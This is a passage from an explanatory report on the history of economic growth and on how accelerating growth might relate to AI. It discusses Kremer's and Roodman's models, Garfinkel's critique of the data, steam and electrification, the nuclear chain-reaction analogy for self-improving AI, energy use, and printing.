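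For a second test, Kremer compared regions that could not share ideas. Around 10,000 BC, the rising seas that isolated Tasmania also cut off the Americas and Australia from the Old World and from each other. If all began with similar technology and equally dense populations, the largest should have progressed fastest. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but much of Australia is desert, and Tasmania had simpler technology. Kremer calculates that the technological ranking of four regions would match their order of size by chance only one time in 24.

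Comparing regions at the same date gives better evidence than one rising curve. But the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming, and any of these differences could produce the same ranking. The model also fits the quantities less well than the ranking. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of his estimate.

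### Roodman's curve

Kremer's model describes population, which is a poor guide to output once people become richer. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman used gross world product, the total output of the world economy. He estimated it at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (four million people at $400 each) and $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars.

His example of an economy that invests in everything, including technology, shows how growth accelerates. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can add four units to each input, making six, and output rises to 36. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have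 gone from 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives the technical version. In its main equation, the percentage growth rate of output is proportional to output raised to a power B. Exponential growth would mean B = 0. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, which corresponds to r = 1.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. He also added random shocks, because an epidemic or a lucky invention affects all later growth. When he simulated history from 10,000 BC with different shocks, one of twenty economies took off by 3000 BC and others had not done so by AD 5000.

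When the model starts from output in 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. If the model is exactly right, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but in the model it is still almost certain.

The date depends on how fast the fitted curve is already rising. Ignoring the shocks, the growth rate on such a curve is 1/(B × years left). With 28 years left in 2019, that is about 6.5% a year. Actual growth had averaged about 3.6% since 2000. A curve of the same shape growing at that rate would have about fifty years left and reach infinity near 2070. The recent slowdown therefore matters a good deal, and the model is known to handle it poorly. When Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data, it underestimated output in 1820, 1870 and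 1913 and overestimated growth in recent decades.

Like Ord, Roodman does not expect real infinities and looks for what the model leaves out. It omits the time inventions take to spread, although this delay alone would still allow enormous growth. It also omits natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that growth uses up, simulated output shot upwards and then collapsed to zero, but the model does not account for how people might respond to shortages before that happened. If the long pattern continues, Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible route to another economic explosion. More broadly, he concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could accelerate or collapse.

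### How the loop broke

Kremer's third step stopped holding in the twentieth century. More food had kept more children alive when incomes were low, but as incomes rose, parents' time became more valuable and education more important, so families had fewer children and spent more on each. Economists call this the demographic transition.

Kremer's fuller model predicts the change. Technology improves faster as the number of inventors rises, but population growth has an upper limit. Eventually technology improves faster than population can grow, and income per person rises instead of falling back to subsistence. The higher income then reduces births. Output still funds research and improves people's lives, but it no longer produces a matching increase in the number of people who might have ideas.

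In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, the economist Charles Jones (1999) used a similar loop to explain why living standards changed little for thousands of years and then rose rapidly. Institutions also played a large role in his simulations, especially those that let inventors keep more of the gains from their inventions.

Once the loop weakened, growth in the richest countries settled at a steady rate. Income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes growth in the countries with the most advanced technology as constant for 150 years. He argues that the theory of ideas and the demographic transition together explain both this steadiness and the earlier acceleration. He defines explosive growth as growth of the world economy above 30% a year.

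A steady rate can arise when ideas become harder to find and the number of people looking for them grows steadily. Kremer took a version of this from Jones:

dA/dt = g × P^m × A^f

Here m is how strongly population affects invention, and f is how much existing technology helps to produce more. If f is below 1 and population is fixed, technology's percentage growth rate keeps falling. If population instead grows steadily, technology's growth rate settles at m/(1 − f) times the population growth rate. Kremer's values are m = 1.2 and f = 0.4, so 1% population growth gives 2% growth in technology. He chose these values partly to produce the 2%, so the result shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't test it.

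Roodman finds the explanation incomplete. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet growth in income per person did not fall with it. One reply is that the number of researchers grew faster than the population, because a rising share of people went into research and more countries joined in. That can sustain growth for a long time, but the share cannot rise forever. Standard growth theory offers little help, because Robert Solow's model produces steady growth by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate.

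Even the steadiness is disputed. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) studied total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital do not explain. He found that it rises by roughly equal amounts each year rather than equal percentages, so its percentage growth slowly falls. This corresponds to r = 0 in the growth equation. Over the longer past, he sees straight-line growth that became steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) supports the same pattern and finds that professional forecasts follow it too. If these papers are right, the modern economy has had several modest changes of pace and no built-in tendency to accelerate between them.

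### Garfinkel's critique

Much of the long record may be too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The main source for Kremer's series is a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who defended their early figures but joked that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

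Different datasets partly share a source, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, explains that the economic historian Angus Maddison also relied heavily on the atlas for dates before 1500. Roodman built on Maddison's work. Ashraf and Galor also took population figures from the atlas, so even the evidence for multiplying population by a subsistence income is not fully independent.

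An error in a single ancient population estimate can make accelerating growth look like a slowdown, or the reverse. Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, population growth rose from about 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% afterwards, as we would expect if growth accelerated continuously. But if there were really 255 million people in the year 1, 50% more than Kremer's estimate, growth fell from 0.042% to 0.034%.

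Roodman had checked whether such errors would change his result. He multiplied or divided the earliest figures by almost three, with smaller changes for later dates, and the median date at which projected output becomes infinite moved only between 2043 and 2050. But he shifted all the early figures in the same direction, so this is a weak test of an error in one century's figure that makes growth before it look too slow and growth after it too fast.

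Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up greatly around the industrial revolution but doubts that this continued an older trend. Using Kremer's figures only up to 1700, he could not rule out plain exponential growth. A one-off change in how the economy worked fits about as well, and he leans towards it more for historical than statistical reasons.

One reason is that industry began in a small part of the world. China had roughly thirty times as many people as Britain and comparably advanced technology, so a theory based on population size doesn't obviously explain why Britain industrialised first. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that trade had raised British wages and coal was cheap there, so it was worth inventing machines that saved labour by burning coal.

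Another reason is that farming economies seem to have grown differently. In Garfinkel's reading, China's history between AD 200 and 1800 was mostly one of new crops, cleared land and wider markets, with few new machines. The supply of energy was limited because almost all of it came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Coal removed that limit. Economies today also grow at very different rates for reasons other than size. South Korea, for example, has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea. If every country once faced the same barrier, growth could have been slow everywhere until one of them removed it.

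### The defenders' reply

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the year 1 to 1500 were very noisy and that discarding them removed some of the evidence for continuous acceleration. He thought the rest of the case held up, because a single curve has fewer parameters than a series of separate growth modes, so a similar fit is stronger evidence for it. He added that after 1500, where the data are better, the growth rate rose over several centuries instead of switching from one steady rate to another.

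Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years would look much the same. He also found it unlikely that such a simple model could describe hunters, farmers and factory workers. It is hard to settle with the existing data whether simplicity or historical detail should count for more, and he considers the two accounts about equally plausible.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to size, which means B = 1. Any B above zero still implies accelerating growth and an eventual infinity, and Roodman's own estimate was only 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the point. Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, since his model had not predicted the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky uses the long acceleration in his argument that this century may be unusually important. His best guess, in Cold Takes' *A note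 on historical economic growth*, is that the data are a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

### Another acceleration and its possible causes

The dispute changes forecasts less than one might expect. If growth has jumped twice, a simple outside view, or forecast based on similar past cases, still makes another jump fairly likely at some point. Garfinkel thinks such a forecast should put the probability above 50%, though it would give no date. From history alone, Christiano concluded "maybe, maybe not", which he considered an important change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. Steady growth of 2% has lasted about 150 years, a short part of the record, so it is weak evidence that growth can never speed up again.

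The size of a technology's market helps explain why so few inventions have changed total output. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out in the same discussion that an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected measured output, because most of the economy was farming. Farming changed nearly everybody's work, while industry began in a few trades and took much longer to affect the whole economy.

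None of this identifies intelligence as the cause. In Kremer's model, inventions depend on each person's inventiveness (g) times the population (P), so doubling either has the same effect, and we cannot tell from total growth which one rose. Kremer kept g constant, and the loop still produced the acceleration. Where g did rise, schools, property rights or contact between inventors could have raised it without any change in innate intelligence. Hanson guesses that people became better at sharing innovations, which would not require such a change either, and Allen gives much of the credit to wages and coal.

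The loop suggests one way growth could accelerate again. It weakened when extra output stopped producing extra people, so it could recover if output could buy something else that produces ideas. Machines that could do research would meet that condition even if they were no more intelligent than human researchers, provided they were cheap enough to build in large numbers.

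## Steam, electricity and nuclear power

Coal freed industrial economies from relying on each year's plant growth for energy, and some writers have concluded that energy drives history and ideas follow. The American historian Henry Adams was one of the first to put numbers on this view. Between 1904 and 1909, he used the growth of coal power to forecast a break in human history within decades.

### Henry Adams's forecast

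In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), Adams measured progress by the useful power the world got from coal, which he estimated had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. People burned more coal over that period, and engines also came to get three or four times as much power from each ton. Six doublings make a 64-fold increase, so coal use must have grown between 16- and 21-fold, doubling every 14 or 15 years. Better engines supplied the rest, between a quarter and a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale, so a good part of the increase in Adams's measure of energy came from knowing how to use coal better.

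He checked the rate against ocean steamers. An Atlantic steamer in 1905 could have 30,000 horsepower, and halving that for each earlier decade gave him 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. Early Atlantic steamers did have a few hundred horsepower, though the largest ships are a poor guide to the world's energy use. He had no statistics for the years before 1820, so he guessed that power had doubled every 25 or 50 years in the eighteenth century and applied the same rate back to 1400, admitting that other formulas would do as well.

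Adams also noticed that the number of researchers had grown from a few hundred at most in 1838 to many thousands in 1905. In his theory, energy attracted these minds, much as the sun attracts a comet. In Good's theory, by contrast, minds produce the technology. Energy and research grew together, which fits either theory. Each may also have driven the other, if coal wealth paid for research that then produced better engines.

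According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*, Adams expected until 1893 that growth would end because coal would eventually run short. Then he saw the dynamos at the Chicago World's Fair and began to imagine "infinite costless energy within a generation". By 1904 he was predicting that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power, and that the human mind "would need to jump" to keep up.

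Adams tried to date the jump in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, a 1909 essay collected in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He thought the human mind passed through phases, much as water changes suddenly from ice to liquid and from liquid to steam. He assumed that each phase's length in years was the square root of the previous one's. The mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the religious phase before it should have lasted 300², or 90,000 years. An electric phase would last √300 years, about seventeen and a half by his reckoning, and end in 1917. A final "ethereal" phase of pure mathematics would last about four years and bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, thought would reach its limit in about 2025.

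This rule has no definite meaning because its result depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the electric phase lasts five years if we count in months. If we count in decades, it lasts about 55 years.

Adams did not commit himself on whether, at the limit, thought would settle into a long stationary period or people would take control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale". A forecast that allows for both is hard to refute. The ten-year doubling is easier to test, since it implies growth of about a thousandfold in a century. World energy use rose only about tenfold in the twentieth century, and better engines and power stations cannot account for the missing factor of a hundred. Adams was right that radium pointed to an enormous store of energy in the atom, but using that energy did not bring growth back to a doubling every ten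 years.

### Steam and the coal mine

Growth in Britain, which led the world in steam, was already slower than Adams's rate when he wrote. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives estimates of the horsepower available from steam engines, waterwheels and windmills.

| Year | Steam | Water and wind | Steam's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 80,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 135,000 | 21% |
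| 1830 | 160,000 | 180,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 240,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 183,000 | 98% |

Steam power doubled about every 14 years until 1830, every 11 years from then until 1870, and every 17 years after that. The doubling time of total power fell from 40 years to 30, then to about 15. Most of that acceleration came from steam, a small but fast-growing source, overtaking two large, slow-growing ones, and it stopped once steam supplied nearly all the power. A total can therefore accelerate for a century even if none of its parts accelerates much, which is the pattern Hanson's sum of growth modes describes.

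Steam did have a feedback loop. The earliest engines, of the type Thomas Newcomen introduced in 1712, pumped water out of coal mines. Drier mines could go deeper and produce more coal, and the coal fuelled more engines. A Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. If a mine had to lift ten tons of water a hundred feet for every ton of coal it dug, its engine would burn about 34 pounds of coal, or 1.5% of that ton, so the return on the coal burned would be very large.

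Yet the loop did not produce runaway growth, because it needed more than coal. Workers had to dig the coal, carry it to customers and build the next engine, and customers needed a use for the power. A mine with plenty of spare coal did not automatically get more miners or ironworkers. Railways later strengthened the loop by carrying coal cheaply, but in 1870 almost half of Britain's steam power was still in mining and cotton textiles, while farming and most services hardly used steam power.

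Crafts measured steam's contribution to the whole economy with growth accounting, which divides productivity growth among its sources. Steam can raise output per worker in two ways. The first is by giving each worker more steam power. Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Crafts weights this by the share of national income that went to engine owners, which was 2.2%, so the extra power added 3.9 × 0.022, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. The second is by becoming cheaper to produce, which frees resources for other uses. Over the same period, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. Across 9.659 million horsepower, this saved £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national income. Spread over forty years, that adds about 0.05 percentage points a year.

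His totals, in percentage points of growth in output per worker each year, are small at first:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steamships would add about 0.03 points in 1850–1870 and 0.10 in 1870–1910. Steam made its largest contribution about eighty years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, after the classic industrial revolution had ended. Crafts concludes that steam never dominated British growth, and that even before the mid-1990s computing added more each year to American productivity than steam had to British productivity. But his accounts imply that British output per worker grew by about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873, so at its peak steam may have supplied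 about a third of the growth.

Lack of knowledge contributed a good deal to the delay. Watt's engines cut coal use from 30 pounds per horsepower-hour to 12.5, but they worked at low pressure, and in many places a waterwheel was still cheaper. High-pressure engines needed only 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds in the early twentieth. Engineers first used them in the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was expensive. Lancashire's mills had cheap coal, so they had little reason to copy them until better boilers arrived in the 1840s. After 1850, when physicists could explain why high pressure saved fuel, engineers put much more effort into raising it.

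Growth accounting does not measure how much faster Britain grew than it would have without steam, because that would require a model of what people would have built instead. It also misses benefits that engine owners did not collect, such as new ways of organising a factory around steady power. Crafts thinks these spillovers were small before 1850, partly because inventors had designed the main textile machines for other kinds of power, and larger afterwards. Including them would increase the estimate of steam's contribution without shifting it earlier.

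In a later paper, *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) attributes the importance of the industrial revolution to "the invention of a new method of invention". On this reading, better ways of finding ideas mattered more in the long run than steam engines did. The IMF (2025) applies the phrase to AI, which it regards as both a general-purpose technology and a new way of generating ideas. If that is right, the growth accounts for steam are a better guide to how slowly AI might spread than to how large its effects might eventually be.

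### Factories rebuilt for electricity

The economic historian Paul David gave the standard account of another long delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He used the dynamo, which generates electric current, as a precedent to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version, calls both machines "general purpose engines". Drawing on David's essay, Pethokoukis (2023) reports in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* that Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

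Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) gives figures for comparing the spread of motors with productivity in American manufacturing. The motor shares for 1899 and 1919 come from David's work, and both productivity columns are indexed to 100 in 1879.

| Year | Motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
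| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electric motors went from supplying almost none of factories' power to supplying half of it, while output per hour rose by only 1.3% a year. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 5.6% a year. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, began to rise at the same time.

The explanation lies in how factories distributed power. A central steam engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. Machines had to stand in rows under the shafts, even if the flow of work called for a different layout. The belts stretched, and workers in a large plant had to fill thousands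 of drip oilers every day.

The first factory owners to buy large electric motors mostly used them to turn their existing shafts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys in 1895. This could save money if the power came from a distant waterfall, but it didn't change the work on the factory floor. Owners then tried "group drive", in which several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines. They could remove the shafts altogether only with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor.

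Unit drive saved some energy, but the main gains came from rearranging the factory. Without heavy shafts overhead, builders could put up light, single-storey buildings and place the machines in the order of the work. Materials moved through faster, and managers could change one department without stopping the others. Owners usually needed a new building to get these benefits. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to the fact that the old steam-age factories were often still serviceable and scrapping them was unprofitable. Architects and engineers also needed practice in designing the new factories. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* suggests that some owners may have struggled to picture a factory in which everything had to change.

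Electricity was not the only cause of the productivity surge of the 1920s. David and Wright point out that power from large regional utilities became much cheaper after about 1914. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Expensive labour gave owners a reason to reorganise, and a good investment climate helped them do it. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a shared cause, and the industries that electrified most also tended to get more from their capital. But wages rose across industry too, so we can't tell from this pattern how much of the surge would have happened without electric motors.

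Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, expect AI to have its effects sooner than earlier technologies did, because software spreads over networks that already exist. They cite ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months. The American factories are a reason not to read too much into such numbers. Motors already supplied about half the power when the surge began, but the factories still lacked a layout that made use of them.

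### The chain reaction

Steam engines and motors took years to multiply because people had to build each one, whereas the splits in a nuclear chain reaction multiply in a fraction of a second. A uranium nucleus that splits releases two or three neutrons, and each may escape, be absorbed by another material or split another nucleus. The multiplication factor is the average number of new splits that each split causes. Physicists write it as k, but this report uses M to avoid confusion with the constant in the growth equation.

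When M is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out. One split leads in the end to a total of 1/(1 − M) splits, counting itself, which is 10 at M = 0.9 and 100 at M = 0.99. When M is above 1, each generation is larger and the total has no limit until something lowers M. If T is the time between generations, the number of neutrons N follows approximately

dN/dt = ((M − 1)/T) × N

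A chain reaction therefore grows if M > 1 and decays if M < 1. In both cases r = 1, so the growth or decay is exponential, and even a violent chain reaction is not hyperbolic.

Enrico Fermi's team built the first artificial nuclear reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago. They stacked graphite and uranium in layers, with strips of cadmium to absorb neutrons, and measured the neutrons as the pile grew. These readings let Fermi predict that the neutron multiplication factor, M, would pass 1 at about the 57th layer, making the chain reaction self-sustaining. On 2 December 1942 the team pulled out the last control rod step by step. The neutron count rose and levelled off after each step until the last, when M reached about 1.0006 and the count kept rising. It doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down at about half a watt.

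Yudkowsky used this event as an analogy for self-improving AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He noted that the physicists added material slowly and steadily but the result changed abruptly, because an improvement that leads to 0.9994 further improvements is hugely different from one that leads to 1.0006. In the pile, the reaction halves every two minutes at the first value and doubles every two minutes at the second. He also warned against judging the speed of an AI by the speed of AI research, since physicists spent years on the pile but the reaction, once running, moved at the speed of neutrons.

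Yudkowsky's own account of the physics qualifies the second lesson. Most neutrons appear almost at once, with about a ten-thousandth of a second between generations. At M = 1.0006 a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so if all the neutrons had appeared that quickly, the reaction would have doubled in roughly a tenth of a second. It took two minutes because about 0.65% of the neutrons appear some ten seconds late, and at that value of M the reaction could not have grown without them. If an AI's improvements still depended on a few slow steps, such as building chips or waiting for an experiment, those steps could hold it back in the same way.

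The analogy has other weaknesses. Neutrons are all alike, so the thousandth generation splits uranium as easily as the first, but improvements to a machine differ, and the easy ones tend to come early. M might therefore start above 1 and fall below it, as it does even in a nuclear explosion. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium and split less than one kilogram before it blew itself apart. Yudkowsky would answer that a neutron cannot redesign the pile, whereas an AI could redesign itself and so raise M. Whether that would outweigh the growing difficulty of improvements is again the question about returns to effort, and uranium provides no evidence on it. Fermi also had a neutron counter that let him predict the right layer, and no one has a similar instrument for improvements.

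Everything that reproduces also has a threshold at 1. An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average, and fades if each infects fewer. The chain reaction supports the part of Good's argument about feedback, but it doesn't show that the feedback must come from intelligence.

### Why nuclear electricity stayed expensive

Splitting a kilogram of uranium-235 releases as much heat as burning nearly 3,000 tonnes of coal. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Fission greatly increased the power of explosives, but the price of electricity did not fall by a comparable amount.

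A nuclear chain reaction multiplies neutrons, but it doesn't make the concrete, steel, welders and inspectors needed for each new plant any cheaper. A nuclear plant also uses its heat to boil water and drive a steam turbine, as a coal plant does, so it replaces only the coal plant's furnace and fuel. Even if uranium were free, owners would still have to pay most of the cost of nuclear electricity, including interest on money they borrow years before they have any electricity to sell.

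Construction then became more expensive. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering and two colleagues, 2016) found that costs more than doubled among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972. Those reactors were finished before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident cannot have started the rise. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, completed in 2023 and 2024, were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion.

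Supporters of nuclear power blame its cost on changing safety rules, which sometimes forced builders to redo finished work. Critics reply that large, complicated plants are hard to build well, and that each American plant was close to a one-off. South Korea built similar designs repeatedly, and its costs fell somewhat. This suggests management and regulation matter a good deal, though Korean costs fell far less than tenfold.

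Demand was a further problem. Electricity use in the United States had been doubling about every ten years, the rate Adams gave for coal power, and utilities ordered reactors expecting that growth to continue. After 1973 electricity use grew much more slowly, and utilities cancelled more than a hundred reactors.

### The plateau in energy use

Energy use per person in the United States peaked in the 1970s at the equivalent of about 12 kilowatts of continuous power, and is now between nine and ten. In Britain it has fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s, and in many other rich countries it has levelled off or declined. World energy use has kept rising, mostly because of growth in Asia. American income per person has more than doubled since 1973, so rich economies have kept growing without using more energy per person.

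Output had begun to grow faster than energy use much earlier. By Devine's figures, American energy use rose 4.4-fold between 1890 and 1920, while output rose 2.7-fold. Over the next sixty years, output rose 6.9-fold and energy use only 3.9-fold. Electric motors and better engines helped factories produce more from the same fuel.

The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 are the most obvious cause of the plateau, but high prices can't by themselves explain why it lasted. They led people to buy smaller cars and insulate their houses, and the efficient equipment they encouraged stayed in use. Oil became cheap again in 1986, though, and American energy use per person never passed its earlier peak.

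Another explanation is that people had enough of the things that use the most energy. A family that can already heat every room gains little from a second furnace, and a person can drive only one car at a time. Rich countries also moved some heavy industry abroad. Counting the energy used to make their imports raises their totals, noticeably in Britain's case, but even then their energy use has not grown as it once did.

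In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, J. Storrs Hall argues that usable energy rose by about 7% a year, a trend he calls the "Henry Adams curve", until hostility to energy, and to nuclear power in particular, restricted supply. If he is right, the plateau was a political choice that prevented many other advances, including flying cars. However, evidence from France and Iceland suggests that more energy does not produce new technology by itself. France got most of its electricity from nuclear power by the late 1980s, but its economy did not noticeably pull ahead of its neighbours'. Iceland has plentiful hydroelectric and geothermal power and uses more energy per person than almost any other country, but much of its electricity goes to smelting aluminium. These cases do not refute Hall, because neither country had energy as cheap as he hopes for.

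### Energy or knowledge

People who think energy limits growth point out that every process that makes or moves something uses energy, and that no idea can change this physical fact. Standard growth accounting gives energy a small role because it weights each input by its cost, and energy usually costs less than a tenth of national income. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr argued in *The Economic Growth Engine* (2009) that this weight is far too low. They replaced raw energy with useful work, which is energy multiplied by the efficiency with which machines use it, and found that it could account for most of the twentieth-century American growth that capital and labour leave unexplained.

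The disagreement is mainly about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs can replace energy. If they replace it easily, a shortage does little harm. If the elasticity is below 1, scarce energy limits output however much labour and capital are available, and abundant energy adds little once another input is scarce. Stern and Kander (2012) found this pattern in two centuries of Swedish data. Growth in energy mattered most when energy was scarce, and improvements in what workers could do mattered more in the later twentieth century. This also fits the plateau, and it means that energy is a condition for growth at some times and a minor influence at others.

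Those who emphasize knowledge reply that people turn a material into a source of energy by learning how to use it. The economist Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that human ingenuity creates resources in this sense. Uranium was used mainly to colour glass and pottery before physicists understood fission. Ayres and Warr's useful work also depends partly on knowledge, since efficiency is one of its two components. Steam engines went from using 30 pounds of coal per unit of work to 2, so the same amount of coal produced fifteen times as much work.

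But such gains are limited. The later engines turned about 10% of the coal's heat into work, so even a perfect machine would have been less than ten times as efficient. The energy available from new sources is also limited, at least on one planet. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 400 years. At Adams's ten-year doubling, it would take about 130 years.

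## Printing, the telegraph and the internet

A better engine or crop raises output only among people who have heard of it, so growth depends on how well ideas spread as well as on how many there are. In a 2013 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that each of the great accelerations came from a better way to share innovations. If he is right, communication is a stronger candidate than intelligence for the special driver.

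### Hanson's three transitions

Hanson's account of human origins resembles Henrich's idea of the collective brain. In Hanson's account, growth began once people could copy each other reliably. He thinks that a strong capacity for ritual was essential to this, and that cooking, wide travel and even language may only have helped.

In the case of farming, he thinks long trade routes mattered most. A forager had to learn another band's hunting method in detail to use it, whereas a farmer who obtained better seed already had the improvement and could often use it in a different environment. Farmers also stayed in one place, where traders could find them, and lived closer together, which shortened the journeys.

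On this account, industry also began on farms. Amateur scientists tried small changes on their own land and reported the results through societies and journals to farmers with similar crops and conditions. Improvements spread faster this way than through trade in seeds and animals. Machines suited such networks even better, because a machine works much the same way everywhere and its user doesn't have to understand the ideas behind it.

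Hanson offers little evidence that sharing came first in each case. Farming feeds more people per square kilometre than foraging does, so it would have raised the population even without trade. Crops could also be slow to spread. Maize took thousands of years to become a staple in eastern North America after people domesticated it in Mexico, partly because it had to adapt to shorter summers. For industry, Allen offers a competing explanation based on high wages and cheap coal. Earlier work links England's productivity growth to better communications. *The Rise of the Knowledge Economy*, by Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues, describes that work as suggestive and uses the history of the English post between 1570 and 1769 to study one part of the link, letters between scholars.

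Timing is also a problem for the view that better sharing of ideas is enough to speed up growth. Writing let people share ideas across centuries, yet no new growth mode followed it in Hanson's own series. Printing came about three hundred years before the industrial revolution.

### Presses and city growth

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 printers had worked in 205 European cities, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Yet economic historians who study whole countries have found that printing had almost no effect on productivity, and Gregory Clark called the effect "unmeasurably small". Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked for an effect in cities. Few cities have records of income from that time, so he used population instead. Deaths exceeded births in early modern cities, so they grew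 by attracting migrants, usually when trade was good.

Dittmar compared cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not, controlling for differences such as size, ports, rivers, universities and the security of property. The printing cities had not clearly grown faster than the others between 1400 and 1500. Between 1500 and 1600, they grew by about 20 percentage points more than the others, while the average city grew by about 30%.

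Printers may have chosen cities that were about to prosper anyway, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of a press. Durable type required a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony. The alloy was a trade secret, and for decades almost everyone who could make it had trained in Mainz or learned from somebody who had. As these printers gradually spread outwards, cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early, whatever their prospects. Before Gutenberg, distance from Mainz had no significant relationship with a city's growth, its size or whether it had a university. After 1500, cities nearer to Mainz grew faster. When Dittmar used only the differences in adoption that distance explains, the estimated effect of a press rose to 78 percentage points over the century. He found no significant effect when he repeated the exercise with distance from Amsterdam,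 London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg.

The higher figure's standard error implies a 95% range from about 1 percentage point to more than 200, so it is better evidence that printing helped cities grow than of how much. Cities close to Mainz were also close to the Rhine, a major trade route, and the comparison with five other cities can't entirely rule out some other advantage of that location.

Most of the benefit went to ports. Among cities with complete records, the 16 ports with early presses grew far more than other ports, while inland cities with presses had only a small and statistically insignificant lead. Dittmar's explanation is that merchants could learn useful skills from books. The first known printed mathematics text, published in Treviso in 1478, taught arithmetic for trade, and later manuals explained bookkeeping, exchange rates and interest. In later work, Dittmar and Seabold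 also found faster growth in cities that printed more business education. Printing probably did less for industry, because craftsmen still spread most technical skills by moving from place to place. This fits Hanson's idea that how people share an innovation matters, but it also means that cheap books did not carry the kind of knowledge industry would need.

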